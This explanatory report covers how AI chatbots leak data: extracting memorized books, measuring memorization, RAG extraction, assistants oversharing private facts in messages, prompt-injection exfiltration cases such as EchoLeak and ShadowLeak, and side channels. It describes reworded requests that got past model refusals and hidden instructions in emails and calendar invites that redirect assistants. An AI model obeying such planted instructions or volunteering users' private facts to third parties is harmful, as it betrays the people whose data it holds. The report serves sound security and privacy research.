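Ahmed and colleagues gave each model the opening sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the answer was close enough to the original, they asked the model to keep going, hundreds of times if necessary, without supplying any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used an automated method that varied the request until one version got past the safeguards.

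They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. The results for the first *Harry Potter* novel were as follows.

| Model | Versions of the request tried | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
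| Grok 3 | 1 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Even GPT-4.1's 4% is about 3,200 words. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter and refused to continue. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. But most attempts on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and the method failed on all four models for one novel, *The Duchess War*.

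Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and reported the run that recovered the most, so the table doesn't rank the models by safety. Newer models have since replaced all four. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface by the end of November 2025, but on 9 December the method still worked on some of the systems tested.

### When a match proves memorization

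A model can reproduce a passage without having memorized it, because the prompt contains the passage or because the words are easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, July 2026) argues that reproduction is evidence of memorization only if the model reproduces the text much more often than comparable text it was not trained on.

The simplest example from Cooper and colleagues is a request to repeat a sentence. A capable chatbot repeats a new sentence as well as one from its training data, so success isn't evidence of memorization. A more serious method is to search for a short prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence. The method's inventors had found such a prompt for a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues did the same with Llama 2, but they also found a prompt for a remark that a basketball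 player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

They then tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 matched passages from after it. The model received 50 tokens of each passage. It correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the passages from its training period and 1.84% of the later ones, the latter being the false-positive rate. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% was too high, because it came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

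The method also works with probabilities. Suppose a tester has 999 matched passages that were not in the training data and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. The tester ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each and takes the tenth-highest value as the threshold. A suspected training passage counts as memorized only if its probability exceeds the threshold. If the passage was new and comes from the same kind of source, it has at most a 10 in 1,000 chance of being counted as memorized.

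The probability above which a passage counts as memorized can be extremely low. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues compared books from its training data with newer books by the same authors. After they removed quotations of older works from the newer books, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a *Hunger Games* novel, no remaining 50-token passage had a probability above 10⁻²¹. A passage from *The Da Vinci Code* above that book's threshold was therefore probably memorized, even if nobody could ever get the model to write it by sampling. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of producing a passage requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

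By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker could extract only 12.3% word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper and colleagues want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes both tests. The smaller number is usually the relevant one for someone worried about leaks, though a better extraction method could raise it.

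The argument also counts against *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a widely noticed paper that reported that models given further training could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, one of the researchers behind the matched tests, objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that this figure counts matches of only five words. A phrase that short, such as "two cups on the table", could come from almost any novel. The figure also pools 100 outputs for every excerpt, and the prompts contain detailed summaries that may give away the wording. Cooper accepts the earlier paper's separate finding that some outputs matched books for hundreds of words in a row.

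Other researchers argue that extraction is unreliable evidence because models sometimes complete text they weren't trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies of such text may well have been in the training data. The book experiments by Ahmed and colleagues hold up fairly well against this objection. Their one control was a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and none of the models could continue even its opening. One book is a small control group, but a model could not plausibly guess thousands of consecutive words of *Harry Potter* from the first sentence.

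### A book, an email and a customer's chat

Anyone can buy Harry Potter or borrow it from a library, so extracting it from a model may harm the author and publisher but doesn't breach confidentiality. The dispute is mainly about copyright. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. In November 2025, a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, while an English court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. US courts have not yet decided the question. If a model legally contains a copy, downloading its weights makes another copy, even if nobody asks for the text. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where extracting the work is straightforward, so the number of attempts and the cost of extraction would matter legally.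 Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits.

A company might accidentally put its staff's emails on an open web server, where a program that collects training data copies them. The staff never agreed to make their messages public. The company can delete the page, but a model trained on the copy may still output passages to anyone who finds the right prompt. Nasr and colleagues may have missed such cases because they confirmed personal details by finding them in existing web data. A model is less likely to memorize a single email than a popular book. The email's signature is more likely to be memorized than the rest of it, because the same name and phone number appear under every message the person sends.

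The lamp shop has the clearest duty towards its own customers. It might fine-tune a rented model, which means training it further, on last year's chats to make the chatbot better at handling returns. Ana gave the shop her address to have a lamp delivered. If the chatbot later gives that address to another customer, the shop has breached her confidentiality just as it would by attaching the wrong order record.

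Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much training data a task bot reveals in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 8,438 public dialogues about topics such as restaurants, trains and hotels, which stood in for private chats. Before each reply, a task bot writes a short record of what the customer wants, for example a Spanish restaurant at 19:00 for three people, with a phone number. The researchers tried to extract these records because the bot had been trained to write them, not the customers' own words.

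The researchers had the bot write 10,000 records without giving it information about any customer. It produced only 336 correct records, about 14% of the distinct ones. They then ranked the records with their own membership inference score, which corrects for phrases that the bot assigns a high probability in any context. Of the top 100, 42% were correct. When they supplied part of a real record and asked for the rest, at best over 70% of the top-ranked records were correct. In the best case, every individual value in the top-ranked set, such as a name or time, also occurred in the training data, though not always in the same combination.

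Knowing more of a record did not always help the attacker extract the rest. Accuracy fell as the known part grew to about six details and rose again only after that. Later details are harder to extract, even though the attacker has more context, because they are repeated less. The bot writes a new record at every turn, so in a ten-turn chat a detail from the first turn appears in ten records, while a detail from the last turn appears in one.

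These figures probably overstate the danger for the lamp shop. The attacker needed to see the probability of each token, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. The more successful tests also required real fragments of the training data, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest an insider could find in debugging logs. The objection about matched controls also applies here, because a record counted as correct if it matched any training record or part of one. A booking for two people on a Friday train will match somebody's, whether or not the model memorized it. Measuring the leak properly would require comparing the results with similar bookings that the bot had never seen.

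Fine-tuning can also make a model release text from its original training data. Cooper describes a 2024 experiment in which Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles it had already memorized. By fine-tuning a model, the lamp shop could therefore weaken the developer's protections, even if the shop's own data contained nothing sensitive.

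### How well the defences work

Developers can remove duplicates from the training data, since repetition strengthens memorization, but the evidence that this reduces copying is weaker than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of the open model Pythia trained on ordinary and deduplicated data, at two model sizes. The deduplicated versions copied slightly more training text. At the larger size, copied text made up 0.60% of tokens with deduplication and 0.55% without it. Removing duplicate documents leaves passages that recur in otherwise different documents, which may be part of the reason. Developers also repeat good documents on purpose. Google's training mixture for Gemma 2 included some documents up to seven times. Deduplication can still protect an email that appears on fifty websites, but it doesn't guarantee protection for text that appears only once.

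Output filters and trained refusals work later, when the model answers. In the book experiments, both stopped some requests and failed on others. Gemini returned empty answers when its output triggered Google's safeguard against reciting copyrighted text, but Ahmed and colleagues found settings that avoided this. They got Claude to continue by requesting shorter passages. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later answered the same one. A filter also needs something to compare the answer with. A company can keep an index of famous books, but an index of private chats would be a second store of confidential data that somebody might steal.

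Unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen text from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. This would help a shop whose customer asks it to delete her data, but it is hard to show that unlearning has worked. A model that no longer outputs a passage may have lost it, or may only have stopped producing it under the prompts tested, as ChatGPT had before the repeated-word attack. Cooper and colleagues stress that failing to extract a passage isn't evidence that the model hasn't memorized it. Without a test that shows whether the data has been removed or only suppressed, a shop shouldn't promise a customer that unlearning has deleted it. Retraining without the data would justify that promise much better, but costs far more.

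Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee, which limits how much any one training example can change the probability of any outcome. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters, trained with this protection throughout. At each step, the software works out how each sequence of 1,024 tokens would change the weights, caps the size of that change, combines the changes from about 518,000 sequences and adds random noise. The noise hides the contribution of any single sequence but largely preserves what many sequences have in common.

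The guarantee has two parameters, here an epsilon of 2 and a delta of about 10⁻¹⁰. Training on a sequence can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e², or about 7.4, times what it would have been without the sequence, plus delta, or about one in nine billion. If a model that never saw Ana's phone number had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it, a model whose training data included one sequence containing the number would have a chance of at most about 7.5 in a billion.

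However, the guarantee applies to a single sequence, not to a person or a fact. If Ana's number appears in ten sequences, the factors multiply to e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, which is useless as a guarantee. To protect each customer, a shop would have to treat all of that customer's chats as one unit, which requires more noise or more customers.

The protection worked well in practice. Sinha and colleagues ran the standard test on about a million training passages and found no memorization, even when they allowed 10% of a passage to differ. All the earlier Gemma models, trained without this protection, showed measurable memorization, although the newer ones among them showed less. However, the protection also made the model much weaker, as the following scores show.

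| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that VaultGemma is about five years behind models trained in the ordinary way. It has much less general knowledge because noise that hides a private fact found in only one document also hides public facts that are equally rare. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how to balance computing power, privacy and quality. Sinha and colleagues used a version of this method to choose VaultGemma's settings. More computing power can narrow the gap, but nobody has yet shown that a leading commercial model could be trained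 this way at an acceptable cost.

A company can apply differential privacy to fine-tuning alone, which takes much less computation than applying it to all of the training. That would protect the lamp shop's chats but not the emails and books that the model had memorized before the shop rented it. The shop could also leave customers' details out of the training data and let the chatbot look them up in the order database, where software can check who is asking. Deleting names and phone numbers from old chats may not be enough, because a restaurant, a train and a departure time can together identify a person.

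## Leaks of private data that the chatbot reads while working

When the lamp shop's software looks up a customer's details, it adds them to the model's input at run time. An office assistant may read much more this way, including its user's mail, calendar and files, and its long-term memory, which is the developers' term for notes it has kept from earlier conversations.

This data can leak in three ways. The chatbot's search may fetch a document that the user has no right to see. The user may be entitled to the data, but the model puts it in a message to someone who isn't. Or an outsider may hide instructions in something the chatbot reads, causing the chatbot to send the data elsewhere.

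### Documents the user may not see

Most chatbots that answer from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, it converts the question too, finds the few passages with the closest lists and adds them to the model's input. This matching doesn't take into account who is allowed to read a passage. If the lamp shop stores its returns policy in the same collection as a staff memo about customers suspected of returns fraud, the software may fetch both when a user asks about returns.

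Once the memo is in the input, a customer can try to extract it the same way they would extract a system prompt. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, divide the attacker's query into two parts. One part steers the search towards the passages the attacker wants, and the other tells the model to reproduce whatever the search found. Each query fetches only a few passages, so the attacker sends many queries. These must be close enough to the stored documents to fetch passages, but different enough from one another to fetch new ones.

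An early study, *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024), successfully attacked 25 GPTs in five fields, including finance and medicine. GPTs are customized versions of ChatGPT that users can supply with their own files. The researchers also tried to reconstruct the files behind two GPTs, one of which contained *Harry Potter* text. They asked only 100 questions because of the low daily limit on use. Such a limit slows an attacker down but doesn't prevent them from continuing the next day.

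Qi and colleagues include four defences in their benchmark, which uses data such as medical conversations and company emails. The first is a classifier that rejects suspicious queries before the search. The second is a minimum similarity score for passages, since attack queries often don't closely resemble any real document. A strict minimum also excludes useful passages, and an attacker can get past it by imitating ordinary questions. The third is an instruction to the model to withhold private information. The fourth is an instruction to summarize the passages instead of copying them, but a summary of the fraud memo could still name a suspect. None of the four defences checks whether the user is allowed to read the document.

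Software can make that check before the model receives anything, although a programming error can make the check fail. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, had a fault of this kind, first identified on 21 January 2026 according to Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026). Companies can label emails as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from using them. Microsoft acknowledged in a notice, quoted in Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*, that Copilot Chat was incorrectly processing labelled emails. A code error had let it summarize labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders.

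Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Office365ITPros tested the repaired version with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content.

Microsoft emphasized that nobody had seen data they weren't already authorized to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), a post on a small website, objects that this misses the purpose of the labels. People generally wrote the emails in their own Sent Items and Drafts, so the direct harm was probably small. But Copilot still breached confidentiality, because these companies had restricted what it could read.

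### Data for the wrong recipient

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to write to her landlord about a broken heater, and the letter mentions her divorce, which the assistant read about while working. Ana was entitled to see everything the assistant read, but the landlord should not have been told about the divorce.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting where the information was first shared. For example, a doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with another doctor but not with a bank's loan officer.

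In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow such norms. They generated ten fictional people with an average of 147 facts each, such as an income or an illness, and gave a model all of one person's facts as memories. The model then wrote messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. GPT-5 had judged whether each fact was necessary or inappropriate for each task, from the viewpoints of people with strong, moderate and weak concerns about privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all the judgments agreed. An average task had about 7 necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones.

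They measured completeness, the share of necessary facts that a message included, and violations, the share of facts that the model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have. Each model attempted every task five times. GPT-4o had the fewest violations, 14.8%, but also the lowest completeness, 44%. Qwen-3 32B reached 57.6% completeness with 69.1% violations. GPT-5 was in between, with 56.6% completeness and 25.1% violations. The models usually picked the right subject but included too much detail. One message to a company's benefits coordinator included the employee's divorce case number.

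The violation rates are higher than the chance of a leak in a typical message, because a fact counts as violated if it leaks even once. On average, a fact was inappropriate to share in about 26 tasks, so it had about 130 chances to leak over five attempts at each task. If every chance carried the same risk, a leak probability of 0.22% per message, or about one in 450, would produce GPT-5's 25.1% violation rate. The cumulative risk still matters because people use an assistant repeatedly. With one attempt per task, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40.

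*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided the benchmark for its main experiments because many of the memories make sense only together and a large share of the published labels are empty, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of the empty labels may be deliberate, since Mireshghallah and colleagues left out every case on which the judgments differed.

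They also tested only single messages. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) used the same fictional people in conversations between two AI agents, one of which played a role such as landlord or psychiatrist. Leakage was up to three times as high after six turns as after one. The models tested were all openly available ones with 4 to 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading commercial models.

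The best evidence on newer models comes from *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), which presents 265 workplace scenarios in which a team shares an AI system. Every task can be solved without revealing anything private. In one arrangement, a single assistant had everyone's data. In another, each person had a separate assistant, which had to ask the others for information. All the assistants had strict instructions to protect privacy.

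| Model | Inappropriate facts used, shared assistant | Inappropriate facts used, separate assistants | Hidden facts that reached the wrong person, separate assistants | Tasks solved, separate assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 11.9% | 13.1% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 59.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 19.7% | 15.2% | 57.8% |

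All four models used facts inappropriately less often when the data was separated, but they also solved fewer tasks. GPT-6 Astra had solved 76.3% of the tasks with the shared assistant. The violation rates count a fact if it appeared in any of three runs. They also include facts that the model only wrote down while gathering information, so not all of them would have reached an outsider.

Most of the errors involved facts that seemed useful. With the shared assistant, GPT-5.6 Sol used 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to information the task required, such as the medical appointment that explains why a colleague is unavailable at ten o'clock.

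Researchers disagree on whether better models leak less. Fairoze and colleagues found that more capable models leak more of their context, and Sharma and colleagues found that models that shared more of the necessary facts also shared more of the inappropriate ones. The newer results don't follow such a simple pattern. Although Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are both leading models, one used twice as many inappropriate facts as the other with the shared assistant. The effect of step-by-step reasoning is also unclear. It reduced violations by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in the tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues but slightly increased leakage by smaller Qwen models in the conversations.

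### Instructions hidden in an email

Ben works in the lamp shop's office and has an AI assistant that can read his mail and the company's files. An attacker sends him an email that looks like an ordinary enquiry but includes instructions for the assistant. The attack can work even if Ben never opens the email. When he later asks the assistant a question, its search fetches the email along with some internal documents. The model may then follow the attacker's instructions as if they were Ben's, find the data the attacker wants, and put it somewhere the attacker can see.

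This attack requires untrusted text in the model's input, private data the model can read, and a way for that data to reach the attacker. The untrusted text carries the attacker's instructions. If the model can't read any private data, it can follow those instructions but has nothing to reveal. The data stays inside the company if it has no way out, though the attacker's text could still make the assistant give Ben a false answer or, as later sections describe, no answer at all.

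EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security discovered, combined all three. The paper *EchoLeak* (2025) reconstructs the attack. An email from outside got past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections. Copilot then fetched private data and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software was supposed to remove outside links, but it missed one way of writing them. The user would not have had to click anything, because the program loaded the image automatically when the answer appeared and sent the data along with the request. The program accepted images only from approved addresses, but one of Microsoft's own approved services could pass the request on to the attacker's address.

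*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no attack on customers. EchoLeak shows that the attack was possible in a widely used product, but not that anyone lost data to it.

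*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot attack that hid the data in a link the user had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Amazon blocked the same kind of leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. Removing links makes an assistant only slightly less useful, whereas a mail assistant that can't read outside mail or private files is of little use.

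It is difficult to find every path through which data can leak. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack that needed no link. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with hidden instructions. When the user asked about the day's meetings, Gemini created a new event and wrote a summary of the private meetings into it. The attacker could read that event under many companies' settings. Google has since fixed the flaw.

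In an attack called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send data from the user's Gmail account to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring software on the user's network might never have detected it. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes a variant called ZombieAgent, which supplied a separate ready-made address for each letter and digit. The chatbot could spell out the data by opening these addresses in the right order. A rule against adding data to an address wouldn't stop this, because the chatbot doesn't change any of the addresses. The attack could also store instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, where they would affect later conversations.

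In another case, data could leak through OpenAI's own systems. ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are meant to be isolated from those of other users. But according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, researchers at the security company Check Point found that all the containers could use the same internal service for installing software. Code in one container could attach notes to items there, and code in another could read them. In a demonstration, the researchers used this to pass a victim's Gmail data to another account. OpenAI fixed the flaw after they reported it.

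TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, published in August 2026, reports a newer chain of flaws that let attackers combine malicious links with false entries in Copilot's memory. Microsoft has fixed these flaws too.

A company can also divide the work between two assistants, one that reads outside mail and one that reads private files. This helps only if the two assistants are properly separated. If the first passes a summary of an email to the second, the summary may contain the attacker's instructions.

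### Permission checks and discretion

A program can check permissions exactly. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule for assistants that take part in several conversations. The software tags each memory with its audience, the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. It later gives the memory to the model only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to that audience. If V is the set of current viewers and A is the memory's audience, the condition is

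V ⊆ A,

which means that every member of V is also a member of A.

Suppose Ben and his colleague Carla discuss her salary with the assistant. The audience for that information is Ben and Carla, so the assistant can use it when it talks to either or both of them. If Dev joins, someone outside that audience is present, so the software leaves the salary out. The assistant can still use something all three discussed when Ben and Carla talk to it alone. If the software can't tell who is present, it assumes that anyone might be and supplies only public information.

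Liu tested the rule in 79 artificial scenarios, and no forbidden memory entered the model's input. This result follows from the rule itself, so the test checks that the software works as designed. The rule depends on accurate information about who is in the conversation. Some stored summaries combine facts from several audiences and can't be checked fact by fact, so the system withholds them from everyone except the assistant's owner. The system also gives the same "not found" reply whether a database entry is missing or forbidden. Copilot's reply about Project Bunny, by contrast, confirmed that the email existed. That hardly matters to the email's author, but a similar reply about a planned takeover could reveal the plan.

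Asking the model to be discreet offers no comparable guarantee. A model that reveals a fact in one of every 1,000 conversations will reveal it about ten times in 10,000. When Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 stricter privacy instructions, it committed fewer violations but also left more of the necessary facts out of its messages. Gupta and colleagues added a separate filter, PrivacyChecker, to the shared assistant running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The filter cut the inappropriate use of facts from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of necessary facts used also fell, from 97% to 77.9%.

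Training may work better than instructions. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to judge what each situation allows and kept its violations on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, down from about 26% before training. But later training may undo such gains. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model fine-tuned to be more helpful can start volunteering private memories where they don't belong, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

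Companies should therefore use software to check permissions wherever a rule can determine who may see which data. This reliably prevents the first kind of leak if the software and the permissions are correct. It wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot's user was allowed to read the stolen data. But it limits the loss, since an attacker who deceives an intern's chatbot can get only what the intern can read.

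Permission checks also don't solve the problem of Ana's letter. If the software counts only Ana as a viewer, the assistant can use all her memories, including the divorce. If it counts the landlord too, the assistant can use only what he already knows, so it can't tell him about the heater. Someone has to judge which new facts he needs. The assistant can show Ana the letter before sending it, so that she can delete the sentence about her divorce. This would not have helped against EchoLeak, where the data left as soon as the answer appeared on the screen.

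## Leaks that bypass the model: software faults, exposed records and side channels

A chatbot can leak a customer's data even if the model's answers reveal nothing private. The software around the model keeps account details, logs and old chats in ordinary databases and sends each answer over the internet. A programming error, a missing password or the pattern of the network traffic can expose information, and neither the model's training nor a filter on its answers would prevent that.

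### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of a stranger's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI traced this to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that connected its servers to Redis. Redis is a fast data store, and OpenAI kept user information there so that its servers didn't have to check the main database for every request.

The servers shared a pool of open connections to Redis. For each request, the software took a connection from the pool, sent the request, collected the reply and put the connection back. Suppose Ana opened her account page, and the server cancelled her request after sending it but before collecting the reply. The connection went back into the pool with Ana's details still waiting in it, and the next request on that connection received them. Usually the leftover data was the wrong type, and the next user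 got an error message. But if that user had also asked for account details, Ana's data looked valid and the software displayed it to them.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI accidentally made a change to its servers that caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active at the time. The information included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers.

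A stranger could see these details only by opening the subscription page during those hours or by opening a confirmation email sent to the wrong person. OpenAI therefore believes that very few people's data reached someone else, though it gave no number. The 1.2% refers to people whose details could have been visible.

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because the fault could have kept showing users each other's data. It restored the service after patching the library and brought back the chat history later, with a few hours missing. It also added a check that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. Such a check can catch a mix-up whatever its cause, including an undiscovered fault in a library.

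### An open database and a "share" button

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported the problem. The exposure was a breach of confidentiality because the users had not made their chats public.

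The ChatGPT and Grok conversations that appeared in search results in the summer of 2025 are less clearly leaks, because their users had pressed "share", which created a web page that anyone with the link could open. ChatGPT users had also ticked a box that let search engines find the conversation, an option OpenAI soon withdrew. Grok gave its users no comparable warning about search engines.

Suppose Ana sends her sister a link to a chat about her divorce. She has accepted that her sister might forward the link, but not that her employer might find the chat by searching for her name. If she only pressed "share", she did not authorize the search listing, and it is reasonable to call it a breach caused by the design. If she also ticked a box that mentioned search engines, she authorized the listing, at least formally. The design may still have misled her, depending on how clearly the screen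 explained that the chat could appear in search results.

Even if Ana makes a well-informed choice to share her chat, it may expose other people who made no such choice, such as her husband if it describes his debts. A developer can reduce the harm by instructing search engines not to list shared pages, while still letting Ana's sister open the link. Deleting a page later doesn't remove copies that others have already made.

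### Reading the lengths of encrypted words

Even a service with no such faults gives something away when it sends an answer. Chatbots normally encrypt their traffic with TLS, the standard method for secure websites. TLS hides the content of each packet of data but not its size or its timing. The size of the encrypted data is simply

size of the original data + a constant.

Most chatbots also stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, so an observer can work out the length of each token from the size of its packet. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example in which the packets for "Port" and "ug" have lengths of 95 and 93. Subtracting 91 from each gives the number of letters, four and two. Researchers call packet sizes and timing a side channel, meaning an observable by-product of computation that reveals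 information. The observer might be someone on the same Wi-Fi network, an internet provider or a government with access to the provider's equipment.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used these lengths to reconstruct answers. In their example, a user asks about a rash, and the first sentence of the answer has token lengths of 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, counting the space before each word. Many sentences fit any such pattern. Even if only two nouns are unknown, one with four letters and one with five, there are at least 795,600 combinations.

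The researchers trained one language model to predict the most likely opening sentence and another to predict each later sentence, using the previous prediction as context. They improved the predictions by training on sample answers from the target chatbot, since chatbots often repeat stock phrases. For the rash question, the attack produced "I need some details about your rash". The chatbot had written "more details" rather than "some details", and the two phrases have the same token lengths.

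The attack accurately reconstructed 27% of answers and identified the topic of 53%. It worked on services from OpenAI, Microsoft and others before the researchers reported the problem. As Cloudflare points out, an observer can't tell which reconstructions are correct, so a convincing sentence may be wrong in every important word. The attack's accuracy varied greatly when Cloudflare tried it on other prompts and models. Cloudflare had seen no malicious use of the attack.

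### Looking for one topic

An observer can find out who is discussing a forbidden subject without reading the text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal such a topic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognize the encrypted answers about money laundering and tested them on 20 wordings not used in training.

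Surveillance depends on a classifier's precision, the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and its recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to traffic with one relevant conversation for every 10,000 others. They reported 100% precision at 20% recall for 17 of the 28 models, and for eight of these, precision was still 100% at 50% recall.

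Microsoft (2025), which employed both researchers, described this result as "no false alarms" but also warned that the figures were projections from limited data. The warning deserves more weight than the claim, because for four models precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions would produce that drop, which suggests that each test used about a fifth of all the unrelated questions.

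A test of this size can't show that false alarms are rare enough. A classifier that wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 5,000 has about a 63% chance of classifying 2,340 unrelated questions without an error. Among 10,000 ordinary conversations, it would raise two false alarms on average. If there were also one relevant conversation, and the classifier caught it half the time, only one flag in five would be correct.

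The leak is well established, at least for this topic and the models of that time. An internet provider could also watch the same customer for months, and several flags would be much stronger evidence than one. A government that wanted a list of people to investigate might accept the false alarms, even though they could harm the people wrongly flagged.

The most recent broad test covers more subjects but no commercial services. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten freely available models. Their classifiers identified the model from the encrypted traffic with 97.7% accuracy. They also identified which of six kinds of request the user had made, such as summarizing a text or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. The classifiers only had to choose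 from a known list, whereas a real observer would also encounter models and requests not on it. Identifying the model still helps an attacker, because a reconstruction attack works better when the attacker knows the target model's writing style.

### Fingerprints from speculative decoding

Many services use speculative decoding, which makes generation two to five times faster. A smaller model, or a search through stored text, guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. The server can send several tokens together if the guesses are right, but sends only one if they are wrong. The packet sizes therefore show which parts of an answer were easy to predict.

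Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested whether this pattern identifies a user's question. They recorded the traffic for each of 50 medical questions up to 30 times, then trained a classifier on the recordings to identify which question had produced a new recording. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

When the output was fairly predictable, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100%, depending on the method of speculative decoding. The 77.6% figure came from a server more than 1,500 miles from the user. Accuracy fell to 24% when the model's word choice was more random. A busy server did not change these results, but simulated heavy load reduced the accuracy of an older timing attack from 14.4% to 6.4%.

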